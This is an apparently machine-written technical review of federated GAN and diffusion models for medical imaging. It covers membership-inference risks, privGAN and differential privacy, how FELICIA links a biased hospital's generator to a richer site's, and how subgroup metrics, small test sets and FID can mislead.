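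The images were poor, with a *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) between 269 and 290. FID compares the features of generated and real images, and a perfect match scores 0. The clinics trained for only two rounds on small grey images, so this is a weak test of the method. Chang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving all the GANs the same basic network design, and averaging weights still did much worse than keeping separate discriminators in the hospitals. One reason, according to Pennisi and colleagues, is that two networks can learn the same feature but store it in different places, so averaging can cancel it out.

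Averaging works much better for diffusion models, at least for brain scans. *Federated Training Performs as Well as Centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (Shaji, Kurian and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same diffusion model, both trained on 7,321 labelled MRI scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. One version trained on all the scans in one place. For the other, the researchers treated five groups of scans as separate sites, each of which shared model parameters and three summary numbers. They then tested how well a classifier trained on real scans could identify the intended diagnosis of each generated scan. Its AUC was 0.934 for the federated model's scans, 0.922 for the pooled model's and 0.920 for real scans.

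However, the federated scans were more alike. Average similarity between pairs of healthy brains was 0.918, compared with 0.905 for the pooled model and 0.896 for real scans. Shaji and colleagues conclude that the federated model reproduces fewer of the atypical brains found in real data, possibly because averaging pulls it towards anatomy that all the sites share. A biased site needs the cases that are unusual at most hospitals, so this loss could matter more to it than the average scores suggest. The study did not break the loss down by patient group. Hospitals using diffusion models can also share only the images, which is simpler. *Regime-Aware Router Learning for Multi-Domain Medical Image Generation with Diffusion Experts* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that pools synthetic MRI scans from each site's own model.

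### Finding out whose images trained the generator

A generator can memorise some of its training images. A *membership inference* attack exploits this to work out whether a given patient's image was in the training set. The attacker already has the image and learns only whether it was used for training, but that can be enough to do harm. Sk., Hossain and Shawon (2026) point out in *FedDP-PALD* that membership in a group of patients with one disease can itself be sensitive. If a GAN was trained only on melanoma patients, learning that a patient's image was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

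*PrivGAN* (Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to attack a GAN to find out whether an image was in its training data. An attacker who has the discriminator can run the image through it and look for a high score, because a discriminator tends to rate its training images as more real than new ones. Earlier researchers had found this nearly 100% accurate in some cases. An attacker who has only synthetic images can check how closely they resemble the image, since a generator's output tends to resemble its training images more than other images. This is usually less accurate, so Mukherjee and colleagues recommend sharing synthetic images without the networks where possible. By that standard, averaging GAN weights is the riskiest of the three routes, because every participant receives a discriminator.

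The 97–99% accuracy that Kamran and colleagues report for their attack on FedGAN does not measure membership inference, which requires telling training patients from other real patients. They trained a network to tell the real training images from synthetic ones, which is easy when the synthetic images are poor.

Chang and colleagues ran a more relevant test on their brain MRI generator, measuring how well an attacker could tell whether it had trained on a given image. They assumed the attacker had 300 real images that the generator had trained on and 300 that it had not, and used them to learn how close the nearest synthetic image comes in each case. On 2,000 images from the other two sites, the attacker's AUC was at most 0.65. When the attacker could instead give the generator the outline from a real scan and compare the result with that scan, the AUC was 0.55. Chang and colleagues consider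 the risk low, although 0.65 is clearly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Both of these attacks start from the finished images or the finished generator, so they don't test what a dishonest server could learn from the additional information it receives during training. The training formula in the 2023 system includes a term that compares each synthetic image, pixel by pixel, with the real scan that supplied its outline. The gradient of that term shows whether each pixel is brighter or darker than in the real scan. The hospital mixes this gradient with other signals before sending it, but a server that collected enough gradients for the same scan might in principle be able to reconstruct part of the scan.

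Two other studies made weaker checks, and neither tested a membership attack. DuMont Schütte and colleagues compared generated images with the most similar training images and saw no copies. Pennisi and colleagues penalised their GANs for making images too similar to real ones, and showed that this reduced the similarity between each real X-ray and the closest match the generator could produce.

### Splitting the data to prevent memorising

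Mukherjee and colleagues' PrivGAN penalises generators for memorising training images. They divide the training images at random into two or more parts and train a separate GAN on each. They then add a *central discriminator*, which they call the privacy discriminator. It receives only synthetic images and is trained to identify which generator made each one. Each generator is trained to fool both its own discriminator and the central one, and a coupling weight, λ, controls the central one's influence.

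Suppose one training image shows an unusual scar. The image is in only one part of the data, so only one generator can learn to copy the scar. If it does, the central discriminator can use the scar to identify which generator made an image, and training pushes the generator to stop copying it. Features that are common in every part don't help the discriminator identify the generator, so each generator can keep them. A later system, FELICIA, gives each hospital one of the generators and uses the same training pressure to correct bias.

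Mukherjee and colleagues tested privGAN on four standard collections of non-medical images. They trained on 10% of each collection and let the attacker use the discriminators to pick the 10% of images most likely to have been used in training. Random guesses would be right 10% of the time. The table gives the percentage of the attacker's picks that were correct, averaged over ten runs.

| Images | Ordinary GAN | privGAN, λ = 0.1 | privGAN, λ = 1 | privGAN, λ = 10 |
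|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46.7 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Clothing | 52.7 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 9.5 |
| Faces | 72.4 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 8.6 |
| Everyday objects | 72.3 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 15.4 |

The attack that needs only synthetic images is closer to what hospitals would face if they shared nothing else. The attacker saw two sets of images and had to say which one the GAN had trained on, so guessing would be right half the time. The attacker was right 62–79% of the time against an ordinary GAN. This barely changed with λ = 0.1 (61–73%) and fell to 52–64% with λ = 10. Protection against this attack therefore takes a high λ, but as λ rose, the images became less clear examples of their class and some classes became overrepresented. Classifiers trained on the synthetic digits and clothing lost almost no accuracy at λ = 0.1 or 1, but lost more at λ = 10.

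### What a formal guarantee costs

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that privGAN offers no formal guarantee. The protection that a given λ provides depends on the dataset, and a better attack might get through. *Differential privacy* sets a limit that holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. It requires a training procedure to give nearly the same results whether or not any one image is in the archive. In the definition used by Di Salvo, Nguyen and Ledig (2025), in *Embedding-Based Federated Data Sharing via Differentially Private Conditional VAEs*, a procedure M satisfies it if, for any archives S and S′ that differ in one image, and any set of possible results O,

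$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(S') \in O] + \delta$$

The number ε limits how much one image can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking a patient is as likely to be in the training set as not. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, the results can shift those odds by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, so the attacker can become at most 73% sure. If ε is 25, the factor is about 72 billion, and the guarantee means almost nothing in practice.

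Developers usually meet the condition during training by capping each image's influence on every update, then adding random noise to mask the remaining influence. Anything the finished generator produces carries the same guarantee. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the generator worse.

Differential privacy can reduce performance enough to cancel the benefit of sharing. When Chang and colleagues added it to their brain MRI system, the Dice score fell from 0.829 to 0.730. The smallest site reached 0.765 with the real scans of its own 14 patients, so a hospital in that position would have done better not to take part.

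Mukherjee and colleagues compared privGAN with DPGAN, a GAN with differential privacy built in. DPGAN with ε at 25 and 100 resisted the discriminator attack about as well as privGAN did with λ at 10, even though the formal guarantee at those values is very weak. When the two methods resisted the attack similarly, classifiers trained on privGAN's images were more accurate over most of the range tested. Mukherjee and colleagues concede that the comparison favours privGAN, because DPGAN guards against much more than the attacks they ran.

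Other researchers reduce this drawback by sharing something simpler than images. Sk. and colleagues have hospitals summarise each diagnosis as a few typical points in the network's internal representation, add noise to those points, and train a diffusion model on the result. In tests on chest X-rays and heart signals, the AUC of a membership attack on the summaries fell from 0.62 to between 0.50 and 0.51, which is roughly chance. A classifier trained on the synthetic representations had an AUC of 0.906, compared with 0.975 for one trained on real representations. The privacy guarantee covers only the summaries, not the model updates that the hospitals had already exchanged to build the shared network.

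Di Salvo and colleagues also use lists of numbers that a large existing model extracts from each image. Their hospitals share part of a small model that generates such lists. With ε set to 1, classifiers that used the generated lists were mostly more accurate than ordinary federated ones. Both systems give hospitals data for training a classifier but no images, so doctors can't check by eye whether the generated cases are plausible.

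### Why rare patients are the most exposed

Patients from a small group are easier to find than the average attack result suggests. A generator with few examples of a group has little to average over, so it is more likely to reproduce those examples closely. Sk. and colleagues note that summaries also reveal more about individual patients when a hospital has few patients in a class. Chang and colleagues say their attacks failed partly because scans of the same body part look alike in different patients, which makes a close match ambiguous. This ambiguity protects patients with unusual anatomy less, because fewer scans resemble theirs.

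An attack's average success rate can hide a high risk for a small share of images. If an attacker always succeeds on 5% of the images and guesses on the rest, the overall success rate is 52.5%, which looks harmless because guessing alone would give 50%. Chang et al. and Mukherjee et al. report only overall success rates, so their results can't rule out this pattern.

Differential privacy protects rare patients because its limit applies equally to every image, but it does so by limiting what the generator can learn from them. If an archive contains k images of a group, removing them all can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(kε), leaving δ aside. With ε at 0.1 and five images, the factor is about 1.65. The generator must then behave almost the same whether or not the group is in the archive, so it can't learn much about what the group looks like. With a thousand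 images, the limit for the group is so loose that it hardly matters, and the generator can learn what those patients have in common while the noise still hides each one.

The same arithmetic weakens the privacy guarantee for a patient who has several images in the archive, unless the developers count all of that patient's images as one. A looser version of the problem affects privGAN, which penalizes the generator for reproducing a feature that appears in only one part of the data, whether it comes from a scar or from the only examples of a rare disease. A helping site can therefore offer both useful images and reasonable privacy if it has thousands of patients from the missing group, but not if it has only twenty.

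## How does FELICIA link the biased site's generator to a richer one?

FELICIA links the hospitals' generators through a central discriminator trained to identify which site's generator made an image. Each generator trains to make this harder, so the biased site's generator can pick up features from the helping site's generator. Rajotte, Ortiz and colleagues (2021) adapted this design from privGAN in *Reducing bias and increasing utility by federated generative modeling of medical images*, replacing privGAN's random subsets of one archive with archives from different hospitals.

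Random parts of a dataset contain much the same mix of patients, so privGAN's central discriminator can tell the generators apart mainly by what they have memorised. Hospital archives can also differ in which groups of patients they include. Training both hospitals' generators to fool the discriminator then pushes them to reduce that difference too.

### One training round

Suppose a skin clinic has few photographs of lesions on dark skin and a second clinic has many. Each clinic has its own generator and local discriminator. A trusted third party or one of the clinics can host the central discriminator. One round of training has four steps.

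1. Each generator turns random numbers into a batch of synthetic images.
2. Each local discriminator rates its clinic's synthetic images alongside a batch of the clinic's real ones. Training adjusts it to rate the real images higher.
3. The central discriminator receives the synthetic images from both clinics. For each image it gives one probability per clinic, and the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts it to give the right clinic the higher probability.
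4. Each generator makes new images while the discriminators stay fixed. The local discriminator's signal shows how to make them look more like the clinic's own photographs. The central discriminator's signal shows how to make them harder to trace to that clinic. The generator's update combines the two signals.

Information about dark skin reaches the biased clinic's generator in the last step. If only the helping clinic's generator makes dark-skinned images, the central discriminator learns to associate dark skin with that clinic. When the biased clinic's generator makes an image with slightly darker skin, the central discriminator is less able to tell which clinic's generator made it, and its feedback pushes the generator towards still darker skin. The biased clinic's generator can therefore learn to make darker skin without receiving any images from the other clinic.

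Rajotte and colleagues chose this indirect route because they assumed very strict sharing rules. A hospital can't send another hospital its real images or any network trained on them, and the biased hospital can't use the helping hospital's synthetic images either. They say that a classifier trained on both generators' images would clearly do much better. Some systems already exchange synthetic images directly, and where hospitals may do this, the case for FELICIA is weaker.

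The strict rules also affect how training starts. Mukherjee and colleagues first train privGAN's central discriminator on the real images for 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) to recognise each part of the archive. They then leave it unchanged for 100 epochs while the GANs train. Without that delay, the loss swings widely at first, possibly because the generators can't yet fool two discriminators at once. Separate hospitals can keep the delay, but training the central discriminator on real images would require sharing them. Rajotte and Ng (2020) dropped the training on real images in FELICIA's predecessor, described in *Private data sharing between decentralized users through the privGAN architecture*. FELICIA's central discriminator also sees only synthetic images.

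### The loss

All the networks train on a single formula. With N sites and a coupling weight λ_i for each, it is

$$\min_{G_1,\dots,G_N} \; \max_{D_1,\dots,D_N,\,D_p} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ V(G_i, D_i) + \lambda_i R_p(G_i, D_p) \Big], \qquad R_p(G_i, D_p) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log D_p^i(G_i(z))\big]$$

The first term, V, is the ordinary GAN formula, calculated with site i's own real images, generator G_i and local discriminator D_i. In the second term, D_p is the central discriminator, and D_p^i(x) is the probability it assigns to image x having come from site i's generator. R_p is 0 when the central discriminator always identifies the site with certainty, and log ½, or about −0.69, when there are two sites and it can only guess. Training pushes the discriminators to raise the total and the generators to lower it.

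If λ_i is 0, site i simply trains a local GAN. Giving every site the same λ turns the formula into privGAN's.

Mukherjee and colleagues say the first term makes the images useful, while the second protects privacy but makes them less useful. Rajotte and colleagues argue that in FELICIA both terms can make the images more useful, because the first favours the site's own patients and the second favours those of all the sites. They also allow other functions in place of the logarithm, so the method works with a family of GANs. They tried it with the original GAN, the conditional GAN and DCGAN.

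### Two forces on each generator

Mukherjee and colleagues worked out what this formula does when all the sites share one λ and every discriminator is ideal. Let p_i(x) be how often image x occurs among site i's real images, and g_i(x) how often its generator makes it. The ideal local discriminator rates the image p_i / (p_i + g_i). The ideal central discriminator gives site i the probability g_i / (g_1 + … + g_N). With these ratings in the formula, the generators' task reduces, apart from a constant, to minimising

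$$2\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{JSD}(p_i, g_i) + N\lambda \,\mathrm{JSD}(g_1, \dots, g_N)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical, and for two distributions it reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, if they don't overlap. To calculate it, one averages the distributions into a mixture m and then averages how far each distribution lies from m:

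$$\mathrm{JSD}(q_1, \dots, q_N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_x q_i(x) \log \frac{q_i(x)}{m(x)}$$

The first part of the task pulls each generator towards its own site's real images, and the second pulls the generators towards each other. Both parts can reach zero only when all the sites have the same mix of patients, in which case every generator reproduces that mix. Otherwise, the best solution is a compromise between the two.

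### An example with two groups

To see where the compromise falls, suppose the only thing that varies between images is whether the skin is light or dark. Dark skin makes up 10% of the biased site's images and 50% of the helping site's. For two shares a and b, the divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{JSD}(a,b) = H\!\left(\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(b), \qquad H(s) = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$$

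If each generator copied its own site, the first part of the total would be zero, but the divergence between the generators would be 0.102. With λ = 1, the total would then be 2 × 0.102, or about 0.20. The total is lowest when dark skin makes up 21.1% of the biased site's synthetic images and 34.9% of the helping site's. All three divergences are then about 0.012, and the total is 2 × (0.012 + 0.012) + 2 × 0.012, or about 0.07. If the biased site has no dark-skinned patients, the total is lowest at 9.9% and 27.8%.

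The table gives the best shares for other coupling weights. The helping site has 50% dark-skinned patients in every row. In the last two rows, that site's generator gets no feedback from the central discriminator.

| λ, biased site | λ, helping site | Dark-skin share if the biased site has 10% (biased / helping generator) | Dark-skin share if the biased site has none (biased / helping generator) |
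|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12% / 46% | 0.03% / 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 21% / 35% | 10% / 28% |
| 5 | 5 | 26% / 30% | 16% / 21% |
| 1 | 0 | 28% / 50% | 19% / 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 43% / 50% | 40% / 50% |

With λ = 1, the biased site's generator produces roughly double the site's own share of dark-skinned images, and it produces some even if the site has none. A local GAN can't do that, because at best it reproduces its own site's mix. A λ of 0.1 is too small, since a site with no dark-skinned patients then gets only about three dark-skinned images in 10,000.

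With a shared λ of 1, the share of the helping site's synthetic images that show dark skin falls from half to about a third. Raising the shared λ further moves both generators towards 28%, which slightly raises the biased site's share and slightly lowers the helping site's. A helping site that wanted to use its generator for its own research or classifiers would have a good reason to refuse to take part.

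A separate λ for each site removes most of this conflict. With the helping site's λ at 0, its generator keeps the 50% share, and the biased site's generator does better than it could with any shared λ. But PrivGAN's resistance to membership inference came from the coupling, so a helping site with λ = 0 trains an ordinary GAN and doesn't give its patients this protection. A small λ above 0 would provide some of the protection but reduce the helping site's diversity somewhat.

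### What happened when sites differed only in size

Rajotte and Ng had already seen a disadvantage for the better-supplied site. Their example was two banks that want to detect forged signatures but can't share their customers' handwriting. For the experiment, they used handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and gave each of two sites between 1% and 50% of the 60,000 training images. One per cent is 60 examples of each digit. Both sites drew their images from the same population, so the experiment tested a shortage of data but not bias.

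Local GANs trained on about 5% of the images or less produced noise, and a classifier trained on their output did little better than guessing. The linked generators made recognisable digits even when the other site had equally few images. When the second site had 25% of the images, the link helped the first site as long as the first site had less than about 20%. At 40%, the link did not improve accuracy.

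The site with plenty of data got noisier images than a local GAN would have produced. Rajotte and Ng suggest the noise could be a sign of privacy, because a blurred signature is harder to match to a customer, and they found that classifier accuracy fell only slightly. Noise might matter more for a hospital whose classifier depends on fine detail in a lesion.

### The test with no overlap

Rajotte and colleagues then tested sites whose images differed, again using handwritten digits. They sorted all the images of one digit into two clusters by appearance. Site 1 received α% of its images from cluster 1 and the rest from cluster 2, and site 2 received the reverse. At α = 50 both sites had an even mix, and at α = 0 each site had only one cluster. The researchers trained FELICIA and two local GANs, generated 2,000 images from each generator, and plotted them over the real ones.

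At α = 0, the local GANs stayed inside their own clusters, and FELICIA's generators made images only at the border between the two. As α rose, FELICIA's images spread over more of the range than the local GANs' images did. These are visual judgements from plots, without a count of the images in each cluster.

Rajotte and colleagues attribute the result at α = 0 to the local discriminator. Site 1's discriminator was not trained on any real images from the missing cluster, so it rejects any synthetic image that looks like one. The central discriminator penalises images that are typical of site 1, so both discriminators accept only images at the border.

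The ideal formula instead predicts that, with one cluster per site and λ = 1, each generator in the best solution draws 29% of its images from the cluster its site has never seen. A weak coupling could explain part of the gap, because the predicted share falls to about 0.1% at λ = 0.1. But the formula also leaves out important features of how GANs train.

Whether border images are useful depends on the trait. Rajotte and colleagues' two clusters had no clear divide, so there were real digits at the border. Skin tone is also continuous, so a clinic with only light-skinned patients might at least get images of medium-toned skin. But there may be no real cases between two types of skin cancer, and an image halfway between them might not match any patient.

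### Why real training falls short of the formula

GAN developers rarely train the generator on the original formula. They use the version Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for practical use, in which the generator maximises log D(G(z)). In Microsoft's published privGAN code, the generators train this way against their local discriminators. Against the central discriminator, they train to raise the probability it assigns to a wrong site. Rajotte and colleagues say they followed a similar process for FELICIA.

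The practical version penalises images of a missing group far more heavily than the original formula does. Suppose the biased site's generator makes an image of dark skin and the local discriminator, which has never seen one, rates it 0. In the original formula, the generator's loss is only 0.69 higher than for an image rated ½. In the practical version, the loss is −log 0, which is infinite. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, proved that this version makes the generator minimise a different divergence, KL(½p + ½g ‖ p). Unlike JSD, it grows without bound as the generator makes images of a kind that the real data lacks. They argue that this helps to explain why GANs trained this way make convincing images with little variety.

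In the two-group example with λ = 1 and ideal discriminators, the practical version lowers the shares of dark skin from 21% and 35% to about 17% and 30%. If the biased site has no dark-skinned patients, its share falls from 10% to zero. The helping site's share also falls to zero, because its generator is trained to make images that the central discriminator attributes to the biased site, and the biased site's generator never makes a dark-skinned one. Real discriminators don't give ratings of exactly 0, so actual results should be less extreme. Still, the calculation is consistent with the digit test, where neither generator entered the other's cluster. It also suggests that a biased site gains much more from the link if it has some real images of the underrepresented group, because its local discriminator then has a reason to accept more of them.

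A discriminator can be too accurate to help the generator improve. In pixel space, real and generated images both occupy thin surfaces that almost never line up exactly. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that in such cases a perfect discriminator exists, and that its ratings are flat around almost every image, so they don't show the generator how to improve. They tested this by training a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, freezing its generator and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even when the images looked very good. When that happens, the JSD stays at its maximum whatever the share of dark skin, so the generator has no incentive to produce a better mix. FELICIA therefore needs discriminators that are accurate enough to detect a missing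 group without rejecting every generated image.

The practical version has this problem too. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains that when the discriminator is close to ideal, the practical version's objective splits into one part that pulls the generated images towards the real ones and another that pushes them apart, which makes training unstable.

With real hospitals, the central discriminator may also learn to tell the two sites' images apart by camera or lighting, which might be the easiest differences to detect. The biased site's generator would then learn to imitate the other hospital's equipment before it learned anything about that hospital's patients. Rajotte and colleagues created the sites in each experiment by dividing a single collection, so they could not fully test for this problem.

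Another gap is that the central discriminator can't check diagnoses for the skin lesion images. Rajotte and colleagues used conditional GANs but, for simplicity, did not give it the diagnosis, so it compares the sites' images as a whole rather than benign with benign and cancerous with cancerous. In principle, the biased site's generator could do well against it by making the right kinds of lesion under the wrong label. The local discriminator does receive the label, but it can't reliably check labels for a type of lesion with very few examples at its site. Mukherjee and colleagues also warn that their mathematical results do not automatically carry over to conditional GANs.

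### Choosing λ and when to stop

In the ideal formula, the missing group's share of the biased site's generated images keeps rising with λ, so no value of λ is best. In practice, the images get worse when λ is too high, so the best value has to be found by experiment. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend tuning an ordinary GAN first and then trying a range of λ values, because the effect of a given λ depends on the dataset.

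Rajotte and colleagues tested different values of λ on skin lesion images by measuring the AUC of a classifier. When they trained the classifier on synthetic images alone, it reached a good AUC sooner with lower values of λ. When they added the synthetic images to the biased site's real ones, higher values seemed to give the best results but required longer training. From about λ = 7 upwards, the synthetic images no longer improved results significantly. A site that wants only a synthetic dataset might therefore choose a lower λ than one that wants to supplement its own images.

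Most of the tuning for FELICIA went into the underlying GAN, which was adjusted on the whole training set before the images were split between the sites. Real hospitals couldn't do this without pooling their images. They would have to tune on one site's archive or a public collection, which could give worse results.

When to stop training matters as much as λ. The quality of a GAN's images rises and falls during training, so Rajotte and colleagues tested the generator at many points, in some runs up to 200,000 epochs. Each time, they generated 200 images per class, trained a new classifier and measured its AUC on 400 real images. Late in training, some generators still made good synthetic datasets, but these helped less when added to the real images. They suggest that these generators had collapsed to the local distribution, going back to making the kinds of image their own site already had.

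With enough epochs to choose from, one generator will score well by chance, so the single best epoch may just be a lucky one. Combining images from several of the best epochs makes the result less dependent on any one of them and adds some variety. The hospital should also choose the epochs using different real images from those in the final test. Otherwise the test score will be too high, a flaw that Bissoto and colleagues suspected in much of the earlier GAN research.

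A biased site has few real images of the missing group to use in choosing the best epoch. Under Rajotte and colleagues' strict rules, it couldn't ask the helping site to test a classifier trained on real patients. It might be able to send one trained only on synthetic images and get back an AUC for the missing group. But the best epoch for a purely synthetic training set isn't always the best for one that also includes real images, so that score would be an imperfect guide.

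## How are gains measured, and what can the measures hide?

Researchers test generated images by training a classifier with them and measuring its performance on real images held back from training. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) describes a version in which the classifier trains only on synthetic images, so its score depends on what the generator captured. Every classifier in a comparison gets the same number of synthetic images. A hospital with its own real images would usually combine the two kinds, either by mixing them in one training run (*joint training*) or by training on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards (*pretraining then fine-tuning*).

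### The measures

Suppose the classifier correctly labels c_g of the n_g test images in group g. For AUC, let s_i be the score of diseased image i, t_j the score of healthy image j, and n₊ and n₋ the numbers of diseased and healthy images.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | $\sum_g c_g \,/\, \sum_g n_g$ |
| AUC | $\frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,j} \big( \mathbb{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac12 \mathbb{1}[s_i = t_j] \big)$ |
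| Subgroup accuracy | $A_g = c_g / n_g$ |
| Worst-subgroup accuracy | $\min_g A_g$ |
| Subgroup gap | $\max_g A_g - \min_g A_g$ |
| Equalised odds | equal sensitivity and equal specificity in every group |

The symbol 𝟙[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Few classifiers meet equalised odds exactly, so Stanley and colleagues report the deviation as the differences between two groups in sensitivity and in false positive rate (the share of healthy images labelled diseased, or 1 minus specificity).

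One measure can improve while another gets worse. If accuracy falls from 80% to 68% in group A and from 70% to 68% in group B, the accuracy gap between them closes although both groups are worse off. Worst-subgroup accuracy would show the loss, but it doesn't measure performance in the other subgroups.

A fall in overall accuracy is sometimes worth accepting to close a gap between groups. Stanley and colleagues retrained the network that had used an unrelated deformation as a shortcut, weighting each training scan by its group and diagnosis. The 20-point gap in sensitivity closed, leaving sensitivity at 84.3% for diseased scans with the deformation and 84.7% for those without it. Overall accuracy fell by about three points, to the level of the network that had never had the shortcut.

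Lin and colleagues use a measure that needs no threshold. For each group, they calculate the chance that a diseased image from that group scores above a healthy image from the whole test set, then subtract the lowest group's result from the highest. On the COVID-19 X-rays, their training method cut this difference between racial groups by 40%, but AUC fell by 2.4%.

### When the classifier just says "benign" more often

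Suppose a classifier's scores for benign lesions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for cancerous lesions follow the same curve with mean 1. The AUC is 0.76. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly classifies 69% of each kind. At a threshold of 1.0, it correctly classifies 84% of the benign lesions and 50% of the cancerous ones.

If the type of lesion that the hospital lacks is benign, accuracy on that type has just risen by 15 points. A table of subgroup accuracies would suggest that the bias had shrunk, even though the classifier separates benign from cancerous lesions no better than before. Overall accuracy doesn't reliably expose the problem either. It falls from 69% to 67% if half the test images are benign, but rises to 81% if nine tenths are.

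Adding synthetic images can have the same effect as moving the threshold, because retraining may lower all the scores. FELICIA's skin lesion results partly fit this pattern, although AUC also rose. When every image in a subgroup has the same diagnosis, as with a lesion type, the subgroup's accuracy is only a sensitivity or a specificity. A better check is the AUC for that lesion type against all images with the opposite diagnosis, because moving the threshold doesn't change it.

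Threshold effects are common with real patients. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each with one threshold for all patients. At the Boston hospital, no classifier had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but 107 had one in false positive rate. The median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, 54 classifiers had a significant difference in false positive rate, with a median of 6 per 100. The classifiers were simple models built on large pretrained networks, so the result may not hold for a network that a hospital trains from its own unbalanced archive. The tests could also have missed moderate differences in AUC, since in Boston a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant.

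*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) argues that such differences can arise because groups often differ in age and in how common each disease is. This shifts their true and false positive rates together, so a single threshold should be expected to give unequal results.

Changing the threshold can therefore remove some of the errors that researchers might credit to better training. Pham et al. (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, reduced the share of rare chest X-ray findings that a classifier missed from 66.5% to 26.9%. A substantial part of the reduction came from a step that changed only the threshold. A hospital should try changing the threshold on its existing classifier before crediting synthetic images with a smaller gap in error rates. But a new threshold can't help if the classifier ranks a group's images badly.

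### Fifty images are too few

If a classifier's true accuracy in a group is p and the test includes n images of that group, the measured accuracy will fall within

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

about 95% of the time. With p = 70% and n = 50, the range is 57% to 83%, or 13 points either way. Narrowing it to two points either way takes about 2,000 images. Small test groups are also why Burlina and colleagues' intervals were so wide.

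Testing two classifiers on the same images reduces the chance error in comparing them but does not remove it. If two equally accurate classifiers give different answers on 10 of 50 images, their measured accuracies can still differ by chance by up to about 12 points in either direction.

Reported gains are usually much smaller. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 126 classification papers from a leading medical imaging conference. The median test set had 500 images, and the median gain over the next-best method was one point of accuracy. They estimated that in 86% of the papers there was more than a 5% chance that the winning method was not really better. Confirming a one-point gain would take at least 4,000 images. They used other data to estimate how often competing classifiers agree, but the conclusion held over a range of values.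 An earlier review from the same group, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), found that only one paper (0.5%) reported confidence intervals.

Noise also makes the measured subgroup gap too large on average, especially when some groups are small, because the gap can never be negative (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022, *De-biasing "bias" measurement*). If a classifier is exactly 70% accurate in every group and each group has 50 test images, the expected measured gap is about 7 points with two groups, 13 with four and 20 with ten. In the Boston X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median AUC difference of 0.060 between racial groups and calculated that chance alone would produce 0.046.

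Counting images also overstates the evidence when patients have several images each. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated the gap in false positive rate that chance would produce, both by treating every image as independent and by resampling whole patients. The patient-based estimate was typically 2.1 times as large.

Synthetic images add noise because each draw from a generator is different. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) drew 60 random training sets from the same pool of synthetic images and trained a classifier on each. They measured performance with the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives sensitivity more weight than precision (the share of positive calls that are correct). The scores had a standard deviation of 0.021, so a single run can't establish a gain of 0.01 or 0.02.

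### Choosing a generator with images the hospital lacks

In the skin lesion experiment, Rajotte and colleagues chose from 2,000 versions of the generator for each pair of coupling weights. They ran the final test on separate real images, but the images they used to choose a version included plenty of the lesion type that the biased site lacked.

An invented example shows how much the choice of validation set can matter. A classifier trained with images from generator P is 75% accurate on common benign lesions and 40% on a rare benign type. With generator Q, the figures are 72% and 65%. Only 10 in every 300 of the site's own benign images show the rare type, so P wins there by 73.8% to 71.8%. On a validation set with equal numbers of each type, Q wins by 68.5% to 57.5%. A study that chooses with the balanced set will report Q's 68.5%, while a hospital that chooses with its own images will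 pick P, which scores 57.5% on the balanced set. The reported score is correct for Q, but the hospital could not have known from its own images to pick Q.

For real hospitals, Rajotte and colleagues suggest choosing the generator using a public dataset, if a suitable one exists, or using the helping site's images with differential privacy. The noise that differential privacy adds to protect patients would make similar generators harder to tell apart, especially if the helping site has few of the missing cases.

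### Why FID is a poor guide

It would be simpler to pick the generator with the most realistic images. The usual score for this is FID, where lower is better. Its features are 2,048 numbers that a network trained on everyday photographs calculates for each image. If μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images, and Σ_r and Σ_g are the covariances (which describe how the features vary together), then

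$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Fréchet inception distance (FID) is calculated over all the images at once, so a small group barely affects it. With a single feature, it reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose group A supplies 95% of the real images, with feature values centred on 0, and group B supplies 5%, centred on 2. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A generator that reproduces group A exactly but makes no images of group B scores 0.018. A second generator makes both groups in the right proportions but shifts every image's feature value by 0.2, perhaps through a slight colour cast, and scores 0.04. Lower scores are better, so the generator that leaves out group B ranks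 higher.

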